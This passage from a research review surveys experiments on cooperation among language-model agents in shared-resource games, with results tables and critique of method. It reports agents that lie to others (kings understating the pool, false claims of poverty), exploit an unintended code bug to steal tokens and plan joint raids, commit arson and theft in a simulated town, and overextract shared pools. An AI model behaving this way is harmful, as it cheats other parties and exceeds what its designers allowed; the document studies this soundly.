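Only the largest model's agents clearly aimed their punishment at low contributors. By the arithmetic above, an agent gains by contributing if each extra token saves it more than 0.2 punishment points. If the table's last column counts punishment points, each extra token saved the 32-billion model's agents 0.25 points, yet they didn't contribute more, so they either didn't notice the incentive or ignored it.

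The prompts may explain why. The contribution prompts that Teo reproduces list each agent's past contributions and earnings but don't mention punishment. If the agents received the same prompts in the version with punishment, the threat of it could hardly have deterred them, because they had no warning and could learn of it afterwards only from earnings that were lower than expected.

This could also explain why the agents hardly ever retaliated. Among people, free riders sometimes punish generous contributors in revenge for earlier punishment. In Teo's experiment, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero at every model size, ranging from −0.13 to 0.12. Two of the three models that punished high contributors did so from the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. The third, with 7 billion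 parameters, punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors later.

Teo considers the results on who gets punished unstable and in need of replication. Also, when the software couldn't parse an answer, it recorded a decision not to punish. This understates how much the agents punished and could hide some retaliation.

Teo then renamed the sanction while keeping its cost and effect the same. The harshest word, "punishment", did not consistently lead to lower contributions than "deduction", "fee" or "points", but the name made a large difference in some models. The 14-billion model ended at 10.70 tokens with "punishment" and 5.92 with "points". The 7-billion model ended at 12.57 with "punishment" and 16.03 with "fee", which is slightly higher than its 15.56 without any sanction.

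Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the cost of the sanction rather than its name. The evidence supports only the conclusion that harsh wording did not reduce contributions further. Renaming the sanction often changed contributions more than adding it did, so a fall of about 2 tokens could easily depend on the wording or be due to chance.

Frequent punishment also made Gemini's agents poorer in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. These experiments all used fairly weak or old models, but they give little reason to expect that letting agents spend resources on punishment will be enough to deter free riders.

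### A greedy stranger at the lake

In the experiments on punishment, every agent in a group had the same instructions. Piatti and colleagues used GovSim to test a group with one deliberately selfish member. Four GPT-4o agents shared a resource for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit without caring about the others, and it had no record of what they had agreed. The group could criticise the newcomer in the monthly discussion but could not fine or remove it.

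| | Without a greedy newcomer | With a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average harvest per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Efficiency | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| Equality (100 = all harvests equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

Each survival rate covers 15 runs, so five groups lasted the year with the newcomer, compared with eight without it. Chance could produce that difference. The average harvest fell by almost half, which is better evidence of harm.

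Talking sometimes persuaded a selfish newcomer to take less. In one run, the newcomer took a large harvest in its first month, then cut back after the others explained their limit. It stood to earn more if the resource survived, so the others could appeal to its self-interest.

The outsider was harder to restrain in a similar fishing game in *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026). A single greedy agent reduced the stock to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure. The study then let the group vote on sanctions, and if a majority voted to sanction an agent, its catch went back into the lake immediately. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight runs for each condition.

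Expelling the outsider and returning the catch after a delay were both less effective. Groups running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone, which suggests that better models may be more persuasive. Unlike a vote to return the catch, though, persuasion works only if the outsider listens.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that badly behaved agents can misuse simple report-and-remove rules to eject cooperators. It also found that rules are more resistant to this misuse when they track each agent's reliability and increase the penalty for repeated abuse.

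### When one agent can take everything

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent more power than the other three, whereas the outsider at the lake had no more rights than anyone else. The design comes from an experiment with people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Four copies of one model share a pool that starts with $120, and what they leave doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120. The pool collapses if they leave less than $12, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds. The agents can't talk to or punish one another.

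An agent gets 33 cents for each dollar it takes from the pool, while each of the four agents gets 25 cents for each dollar left there. Taking more therefore earns an agent slightly more in the current round, but the others lose more than it gains.

There are four versions:

- Four equals choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- Three workers choose first. A boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
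- Three peasants choose first, and a king can then take any amount up to the whole remaining pool.
- The king also tells the peasants how much is in the pool before they choose, and can lie about it.

The experiment covered eleven models, with five runs of each version. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for the six models the paper analyses in most detail.

| | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
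|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. Only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool going in every run with an ordinary king.

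Most of the kings that emptied the pool also hurt themselves. GPT-4o's peasants usually took $12 each, leaving $84. A king that takes all $84 earns $28 and ends the game. A king that takes $24 earns $23, including its share of what is left, and the remaining $60 doubles, restoring the pool to $120. If the peasants keep taking $12 each, this king can earn $23 every round, or $276 over the whole game.

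GPT-4o's kings behaved much like this. In a typical run, the king took about $15 a round until the eleventh round, then about $75 in the last, when there was no future income to protect. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round, which destroyed the pool. The human kings in the original experiment took an average of $18.16, even though they played only one round and had no later income to lose.

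Models overextracted even though they could usually identify the more profitable strategy. When asked in separate tests which strategy would earn more over several rounds, all six models chose a sustainable one over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. Removing the titles "peasant" and "king" didn't change the outcome either. When the prompts called the players Agent A and Agent D instead, GPT-4o still sustained the pool in every run and GPT-4o-mini still exhausted it almost immediately.

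Sometimes the peasants were to blame as well as the kings. With an ordinary king, GPT-5's peasants took more than a sustainable share in 64% of their decisions, and in some of their written reasoning they treated restraint as pointless because the king could take whatever they left. o4-mini's peasants took too much every time.

Kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly by understating the pool so that the peasants would take less. Across the six models, this shortened the pool's life by an average of 0.7 rounds, which could be due to chance. A clearer effect was that the kings took a larger share of the money that was left.

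The boss differs from the king only in having a $30 limit. Pools lasted an average of 8.23 rounds under a boss and 4.53 under a king. GPT-5's pools lasted all 12 rounds under a boss and 3.8 under a king. The paper likens the limit to the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in successful communities, but the limit only makes the most destructive choices impossible and doesn't punish a boss for greed. It is also too loose to protect the pool on its own, because four agents that each take $30 empty it in one round.

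### Will agents make their own rules?

The designers of these experiments chose the limits and sanctions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by contrast, five agents in a fishery could write their own laws as short computer programs. The simulation tested each proposed law and showed the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approved the law, the simulation enforced it in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel someone.

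When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75.0% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could only talk. This difference, from eight models with five runs each, was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, lawmaking raised the rate only from 0% to 2.5%.

Agents were much more willing to limit catches than to expel a member. Catch limits made up 46.6% of proposals, and 35.4% of those limits passed. Proposed laws whose preview named someone for immediate expulsion made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed.

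In a follow-up test, the wording of the preview affected how agents voted on versions of the same expulsion law. Approval was 8.3% when the preview named an agent who would have to leave immediately, and 54.7% when it named nobody and the expulsion would come later. Most voters in the second case still mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

These agents were usually deciding whom to sacrifice when there was too little food, so the results don't show that they would protect a cheat. Procedure did affect their decisions, though. Approval for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when a note said that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the law provided. It fell by only 10 points when a note said that the expelled agent would not survive.

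When one agent could pass laws without a vote, every expulsion law passed, but only 15.0% of groups avoided starvation in the harshest setting, compared with 2.5% under majority rule. That difference could be due to chance. Expelling members early may matter more. All seven groups that first expelled someone in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round six or later. However, the groups that acted early may already have been doing better.

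### Why returning the catch may work where fines don't

Timing matters because fish left in the lake reproduce. Suppose a GovSim lake holds 100 tons of fish, four agents take 10 tons each and an outsider takes 40. The remaining 20 tons double to 40 by the next month. The table shows how different responses would affect the lake.

| Response to the outsider | Fish at the start of the next month |
|---|---|
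| Return its 40 tons before the fish reproduce | 100 tons |
| Return its 40 tons a month later, after they reproduce | 80 tons |
| Fine it | 40 tons |
| Throw it out | 40 tons |

After a fine or an ejection, the other agents would have to stop fishing for two months to refill the lake. If the outsider had taken all 60 remaining tons, the lake would have collapsed, and neither measure could have restored it. This probably explains why ejection and delayed return did worse than immediate return in *Restitution Over Deterrence*.

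A fine protects the lake only if the outsider notices it, connects it with overfishing and cares enough about the loss to stop. Teo's agents didn't respond this way even when contributing more would probably have left them better off. Returning the catch to the lake protects it even if the outsider learns nothing. It also takes away exactly what the outsider gained, so nobody has to work out how large a penalty to set. The voters don't have to give up any of their own catch to do it.

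Fines can work without these drawbacks. The contracts in *CoopEval* succeeded with payments that the agents agreed on in advance and the simulation collected. The money went to other players, whereas punishment in SILICA destroyed it. Nobody had to pay to enforce the $30 limit on bosses either. The failures in SILICA and in Teo's experiment are therefore evidence against letting agents pay to punish one another as they see fit, not against penalties in general.

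No experiment has compared fines with returned catches in the same game with the same models. The fishing study tested its rule against only one greedy outsider, and because the rule relies on a majority vote, it depends on most voters being cooperative. If three of five agents were greedy, they could vote to throw the other two agents' catches back into the lake and keep their own.

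## How much depends on the model and on the wording of the prompt?

GPT-4o had the highest survival rate in GovSim, but populations of GPT-4o agents in the donor game drifted towards giving almost nothing. In *CoopEval*, it earned the least of the six models under every arrangement except reputation. The table compares the four model families that appear most often in these experiments.

| Experiment and measure | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen |
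|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues: runs in which the resource lasted the year | 47% (3 Opus) | – | 53% (4o) | 20% (110B) |
| Vallinder and Hughes: average units after ten generations | 3,000 to 5,000 (3.5 Sonnet) | A few hundred (1.5 Flash) | Under 40 (4o) | – |
| Tewolde and colleagues: share of the possible gain earned, nothing added | 11% (Sonnet 4.5) | 9% with reasoning, 13% without (3 Flash) | 14% (5.2), −13% (4o) | 9% (3-30B) |
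| The same, with a mediator | 86% | 87% with reasoning, 85% without | 76% (5.2), 24% (4o) | 58% |
| Willis and colleagues: cooperation by "collective" programs, public goods game | 68% (Haiku 4.5) | 39% (3.1 Flash Lite) | 67% (5.4 Mini) | – |
| Huynh and colleagues: groups that reached the target | 98% (Haiku 4.5) | 100% (3.5 Flash-Lite) | 70% (5.6 Luna) | 2% (3-235B) |

A model can earn little for reasons other than low cooperation. With nothing added to the games, GPT-4o earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, because it cooperated about half the time and the other models took advantage of it. With a mediator, its problem was poor judgement. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it recognised that delegating was the best choice but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

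Group success can be just as misleading. In the collective-risk game, Qwen's agents gave about 18 units of their 20-unit fair share, but they usually skipped the last contribution, so nearly all their groups missed the target.

Caution might explain GPT-4o's contrasting results in GovSim's lake and the donor game, though nobody has tested this. Its agents in GovSim left many fish uncaught, and its late donor-game strategies aimed to conserve resources. A cautious agent preserves the fish by taking little from the lake, but it also gives little to strangers, which destroys cooperation in the donor game.

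The evidence doesn't support calling any model family cooperative in general. Claude comes closest, since it is never far behind the leader in the table. But the table combines results from four different Claude models, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet failed in every GovSim run without help.

### Does the laboratory matter, or the country?

Two studies from 2026 compare companies more directly by giving all their models the same task. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini with a method that Willis and colleagues had developed for the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

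1. The model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then translates them into programs.
2. The programs play matches of 1,000 rounds against one another. Mutual cooperation pays 3 points a round and mutual defection pays 1.
3. A population of 12 agents starts with four of each attitude. For every match, an agent uses a random program from the set written for its attitude.
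4. The simulation repeatedly copies one agent, favouring those with high scores, and removes another. It stops when all 12 have the same attitude.

If attitude made no difference to success, each would take over in a third of the runs. Zúñiga Bolívar ran every combination 500 times and used three styles of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly, the "prose" version disguised it as something like a trade negotiation, and the "refine" version had the model criticise and rewrite its default strategies.

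A follow-up paper, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), applied the method to four models from Chinese laboratories. The table shows how often the aggressive agents took over.

| | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 16% |
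| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 13% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 23% |

Aggressive programs always did worse than chance, mainly because the other programs retaliated. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs earned little more than 1 point a round against any opponent under the default prompt, while its cooperative programs earned 3 against each other.

Random errors weakened this protection. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive agents took over more often for all eight models under every prompt. When they also started with eight of the 12 places, they won 52% to 80% of runs, compared with the 67% expected from their starting share.

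Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with which company made the model. The default results hardly support this. Of the six possible pairs among the first four models, three showed a statistically significant difference, and all three included Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of these pairs was Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the same result as Claude and GPT.

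The style of prompt mattered at least as much as the model. Asking Claude to refine its strategies raised aggressive takeovers by 21 percentage points, more than the gap between any two models under the default prompt. But the refined strategies were much less aggressive in practice. A population of Claude's refined "aggressive" agents earned 2.43 points a round, against 1 for the default version, so some of these takeovers did relatively little harm.

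In the first study, a model from each company translated that company's strategies into code, so differences in cooperation could not be separated from differences in coding ability. The follow-up fixed this by using GPT-5.4 Mini for every translation. Under the default prompt, four of the six differences between the Chinese models were significant. Zúñiga Bolívar infers that the laboratory shapes cooperation more than the country does.

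There is fairly good evidence against a difference in cooperation between Chinese and American models. Aggressive agents won an average of 5.0% of default runs in both groups. Averaged over all three prompts, they won 12.5% of runs with the Chinese models and 12.9% with the American ones. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two groups had different translators, but it gives no reason to expect Chinese models to be less cooperative.

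The evidence that the differences depend on the laboratory is weaker, because the follow-up tested only one model from each. The differences it found could come from the individual models, as the gap between the two Google models seems to. The models' ranking also changed with the prompt. Of the four, DeepSeek had the highest number of aggressive takeovers under the default prompt and the lowest under the prose prompt.

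The significance tests account only for randomness in the evolutionary simulation. For each model and prompt, all runs drew on a single set of 75 strategies, and a new set from the same model might behave differently.

Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the first study and 6 of 12 in the second. The second count rose to 9 when DeepSeek V4 retranslated about a tenth of the strategies. All the changes were between cooperative and neutral winners, which often behave almost identically. Under the default prompt, for example, neutral agents from all four Chinese models cooperated with each other in every round. The share of aggressive takeovers is more informative than this count, and retranslation changed it by no more than 4 percentage points.

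Using a newer generation of model didn't have a consistent effect either. Under the default prompt, aggressive agents won 2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For OpenAI's models, the figure fell from 14% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini. In Affonso's tests, by contrast, OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over successive generations.

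The same model can behave differently in different games. GPT-4o's populations usually ended up cooperative or neutral here but moved towards defection in the donor game. GPT-5.4 Mini had the fewest aggressive takeovers of the four American models on average, but with a selfish instruction it was the most successful choice in the large public goods groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. Retaliation works against a single partner but has almost no effect in a group of 64.

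### The same game in different words

Bin Tareaf's SILICA audit tested how far such results depend on the wording and layout of the prompt, and whether they resemble human behaviour. It covers 9,115 runs of five games with twelve small open-weight models. Bin Tareaf posted the human benchmarks, and how close a model had to come to them, about three hours before the first run, which makes it harder to choose a flattering standard afterwards.

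The table shows seven of the twelve models. Contributions are percentages of the endowment in the public goods game without punishment.

| | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | First-round contribution | Last-round contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 20% to 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
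| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 97% |

In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed a share of their endowment within 10 percentage points of the human benchmark, but none did in the last round. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose contributions fell over time, as people's do, but it started far below the human benchmark.

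A simple program that contributes according to what others give matched the human pattern better than any of the language models did. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, close to the human figures at both the start and the end.

Even the first-round match may be superficial. Qwen3-14B's average was exactly half the endowment in all 30 runs. Half is an obvious choice, and an agent can make it without weighing the incentives as a person would.

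In the prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation rate fell within the human range. Qwen3-4B never cooperated and Qwen3-8B always did, although they belong to the same family and generation. One model's behavior is evidently a poor guide to how others in its family will behave.

Bin Tareaf then changed one feature of the prompt at a time. Some changes altered only how the information looked, such as giving the agents names instead of letters or presenting a description as a table. Others altered the content, such as telling an agent to be self-interested. Changes in content had a statistically significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons, compared with 8 of 71 for changes in appearance.

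A few of the changes to the prompt's appearance had very large effects. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, from 85% to about 27%, and by 40 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The payoffs and words were the same in both versions, so much of the models' apparent willingness to cooperate depended on the order of the options.

Many researchers routinely ask models to reason step by step to get better answers, but doing so reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation from 100% to about 1%. Li and Shirado found a smaller drop when GPT-4o had to reason before a one-round public goods game.

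### Have the models already read the answer?

Models' training text includes textbooks and papers that describe the prisoner's dilemma, name the best-known strategies and report what people did. If agents behave like people, they may be responding to the situation as people do or reproducing a published result. Vallinder and Hughes also point out that one model's training data may include far more about a particular game than another's, which makes it harder to compare models.

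SILICA tests whether a model works out its choice or repeats what it has read. It changes the game's payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer the best one. Only a model that works out its choice should then behave differently. Removing the game's name from the prompt isn't enough to test this, because a model can still recognise the game from its rules.

In the altered prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns more than defecting, whatever the partner does. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, when their partner can no longer retaliate, but defecting then gains them nothing in the altered version. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models tested showed this kind of last-round defection, which looks like a pattern carried over from the ordinary game.

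Bin Tareaf ran a more precise test with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player who rejects an offer gets 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earns more. Offers of 33 and 37 therefore test whether a player follows the human pattern and accepts, or follows the payoffs and rejects.

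When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the one reasoning model among the twelve audited, used 40 as its threshold for accepting. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which fits a remembered human threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points, so it seems not to have responded to the payoffs at all.

Memorization was therefore only part of the problem. Whether a model could name the game when asked also didn't predict how it played.

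The audit includes a warning against attributing results to memory too quickly. In another game, agents had to agree on a name from a list of ten, and several models agreed immediately. Bin Tareaf first thought they were repeating a known result, but all the agents had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, seven of eight models still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, which showed that the shared order had hidden some real negotiation.

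### Do agents adapt to the stakes and to one another?

An agent that always does the same thing can look cooperative if the experiment rewards that behavior. Huynh and colleagues tested this by varying the stakes and the partners in their collective-risk game across 3,950 games. Six players start with 40 units each, and each contributes 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If the group collects less than 120 units, the players lose what they have left with probability p.

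If each player contributes a fair share of 20, everyone keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when

20 > 40 × (1 − p)

or p > 1/2. At lower risks the group does best by contributing nothing, and when there is no risk a contribution is simply wasted.

Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every risk level above zero, and Grok 4.20 usually gave much more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

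The prompt gave no goal and called the pool a "climate account", so the agents may have assumed they were supposed to contribute. Huynh and colleagues replaced this language with neutral wording and removed the game's name, but most models still contributed when the risk was zero. They then added a statement that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units each agent contributed.

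| | Original prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When the prompt stated the goal, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk of disaster, but they still treated a 10% risk like a 90% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, so contributions at zero risk are better evidence of a fixed habit than contributions at 10%.

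Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain the habit. Using the original prompt, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether players would earn more on average if everyone contributed a fair share or if no one contributed anything. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

The agents responded to their partners. Huynh and colleagues put each model in a group with five simple programs. When the programs never contributed, the group couldn't reach the target, and after six or seven rounds this was certain from the past contributions. From then on, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing, while Qwen and Grok each wasted another 11 or 12 units. The prompt didn't display the running total, so some of this waste could come from failing to add up the contributions.

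When the programs always gave the maximum, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 units over the whole game. It also cut its contribution to 10.5 units in groups with five Grok agents, which gave far more than their share. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk explained at most 5%.

The agents adapted to one another, mostly in simple ways, but hardly at all to the size of the risk. They also tended to give exactly their fair share, which left mixed groups vulnerable to any member that gave less. All-Gemini groups always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen did not make the final payment and the group fell just short.

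### Which findings survive a change of wording?

Several main findings have held up when researchers changed the set-up. In the donor game, Claude's cooperation still grew and GPT-4o's still fell whether the multiplier was made smaller or larger. Willis and colleagues used four wordings for each instruction and found that large groups did worse than small ones at every strength of imitation they tried. In *CoopEval*, changing the length of the record or the chance of another round made little difference to cooperation in repeated games.

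These checks mostly varied the game's numbers rather than the prompt. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not search widely for other prompts and that a different one might affect each model differently. Willis and colleagues used four wordings to average out the effect of any single word, but their evolutionary results don't show what would happen with each wording alone.

Huynh and colleagues tested two complete rewordings. Average contributions from four of the five models barely changed, but under one rewording Grok's fell from 35.1 units to 20.6. Removing two hints about an equal split nearly doubled Qwen's contribution, from 18.4 to 34.7. SILICA's results are similarly mixed. A change in appearance had no significant effect in 63 of 71 comparisons, though ten runs per altered version may have been too few to detect smaller effects.

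How much this matters depends on what the agents are for. Some researchers use them as cheap stand-ins for people, for example to predict how a community would respond to a new rule. Others test the agents themselves because companies may soon deploy them. Vallinder and Hughes say they aim to test the agents themselves. Piatti and colleagues had both aims, since they also proposed GovSim as a way to test theories of human behaviour.

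SILICA's comparison with people reveals a serious problem for anyone using agents as stand-ins for people. The models sometimes matched people's first moves but not their later behavior, which is usually what a simulation is meant to predict. The benchmarks also come mainly from Western participants, many of them university students, so even a perfect match would not establish that a model behaves like people in general. These are not objections to testing the agents themselves, since an agent that will manage a shared budget doesn't need to behave like a student in a laboratory and ideally would cooperate more.

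Memorization is also a bigger problem when models are used to study people than when the agents themselves are being tested. If a model has read the result of an experiment, its agreement with that result isn't independent evidence about people. In a test of agents, a memorized response is still real behaviour, but it may disappear when the agent faces a task that doesn't resemble a famous game.

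When two equally reasonable prompts are worded differently and give different results, a researcher simulating people can't tell which result matches what people would do. Wording also limits tests of agents, because a test shows how a model behaves with one particular prompt, which is useful mainly if the deployed agent will have a similar one. A developer can at least test the exact instructions an agent will use, then vary the incentives and the other agents it meets, as Huynh and colleagues recommend.

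## Do agents overuse shared resources outside these games?

The best-documented real case involves crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages, in this case to gather training data for language models. They have repeatedly overloaded SourceHut, a small company that hosts software projects and lets anyone browse the code. The main first-hand account is *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, in which SourceHut's founder, DeVault (2025), reports dozens of brief outages a week and says he spent between 20% and 100% of his time in any given week fighting crawlers.

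The crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file where a site's owner specifies what automated programs may visit. They requested pages that take a lot of computing to produce, such as the full history of every project. The requests came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, each of which made at most one request in any period DeVault measured, so he couldn't identify heavy users and slow them down.

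Other administrators had the same trouble. One of them, monsieuricon, who posts on kernel.org's server, confirmed DeVault's account from experience. *Thank you, AI* (2026) describes a developer who decided to rely on the large hosting sites rather than rebuild a code server that scrapers had overwhelmed.

In March 2025, SourceHut (2025) began making some visitors' browsers solve a small computing puzzle before showing them a page. This is almost no work for one reader's computer and a lot for a program that requests millions of pages. But in June 2026, SourceHut (2026) reported that crawlers had got past its usual defences, and it switched off many of its web pages to keep the rest working.

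None of these accounts describes a language model deciding what to download. DeVault blames the companies that want the data and calls the crawlers' behaviour malicious. Willis and colleagues cite the case as an example of AI systems degrading a shared resource, but they call the overload accidental. The disguised traffic at least partly supports DeVault's view, since somebody evidently wanted to avoid being blocked, though they may not have wanted the site to fail.

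The case also differs from a fishery because a server recovers as soon as the requests stop, and a company that has already copied a site loses little if the site goes down. The crawlers' operators therefore had much less reason to hold back than the agents in GovSim, who had a selfish reason to protect the lake because they would need it the next month.

SourceHut's second complaint is closer to overuse by agents. In August 2026, it wrote, without giving figures, that projects written largely by AI tend to waste computing time on needlessly complex automated builds, and that owners often abandon these projects afterwards (SourceHut, 2026). It also announced a ban on new work written with language models, though mainly for political and ethical reasons.

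### Many assistants, one service

Assistants could overload a shared service without anyone intending it. Willis and colleagues imagine an online service that slows down for everyone under heavy use, where the assistants don't know who the other users are and can't agree on a limit.

Suppose the service answers 1,000 requests a minute and divides its answers in proportion to the number of requests each assistant sends. If 100 assistants send 10 requests each, each gets 10 answers. If one of them sends 20 instead, it gets about 19.8 answers and the others get about 9.9 each. If all of them send 20, each gets 10 answers again, and half of all requests fail.

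There is less reason for restraint with shared computing time than at the lake, because unused minutes are lost, while fish left in the water reproduce. A selfish assistant would hold back only if doing so led others to hold back later, which is unlikely with 100 anonymous users. Large groups did badly in Willis and colleagues' simulations for much the same reason.

The owner of a real service can often prevent overuse by giving each account its own quota. But quotas fail if one user can appear to be many, as the crawlers did to avoid limits at SourceHut.

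### Five agents and a pool of tokens

In September 2026, a developer who writes as snats put five GPT-5.6 agents in a shared folder, where they could read and write files, and told them to live as long as possible. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats explains that each agent had a budget of output tokens and could draw more from a common pool. They were also instructed to watch for tasks, but none ever came.

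In one version, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool held 2,000. The pool gained another 1,000 after one minute and every five minutes after that. The first agents to notice the pool raced to claim its tokens. Later they left notes for one another and tried to cooperate.

In another version, each agent started with only 2,000 tokens, and all of them had to write in a single file and sign their messages. They quickly emptied the pool. Then they discovered that they could take tokens from another agent by entering its name. The instructions had not mentioned this, and it was possible only because of a mistake in snats's code. Some agents used the file to plan joint raids on others, and agent-1 took 1,750 tokens from agent-3.

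snats describes the result as a tragedy of the commons, but the first version lacked an essential part of one. The pool received the same refill however much the agents left in it, so emptying it did not reduce the later supply. They were competing for shares of a fixed income. An agent whose only goal was to survive had no reason to leave any of it for the others, except perhaps to avoid retaliation.

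The two versions also differed in starting budgets, names and rules for writing, so the experiment can't show what led to the thefts. snats published a few transcripts from one model and did not report how often anything happened. The transcripts do show that agents can find and use a way of taking resources that the designer didn't intend.

### Ten agents in a virtual town

*Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, November 2026) reported on virtual worlds where some populations kept order and others died out. The original report is *Emergence World*, by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI, who ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

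Agents constantly lose energy and die when they run out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. At the town hall, they can propose new rules, which pass with 70% support.

The crime totals in the table cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The last column counts messages in which an agent claimed to have no credits when, according to the records, it had some.

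| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | False claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 7 |

Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed town, and neither document explains the difference. They ran each version several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they report just one run of each and don't say how many runs they did.

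These towns had no shared supply that overuse could deplete, because credits belonged to individual agents. The nearest equivalent was the public buildings, since setting fire to one closed it to everyone for four hours. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down the library twice.

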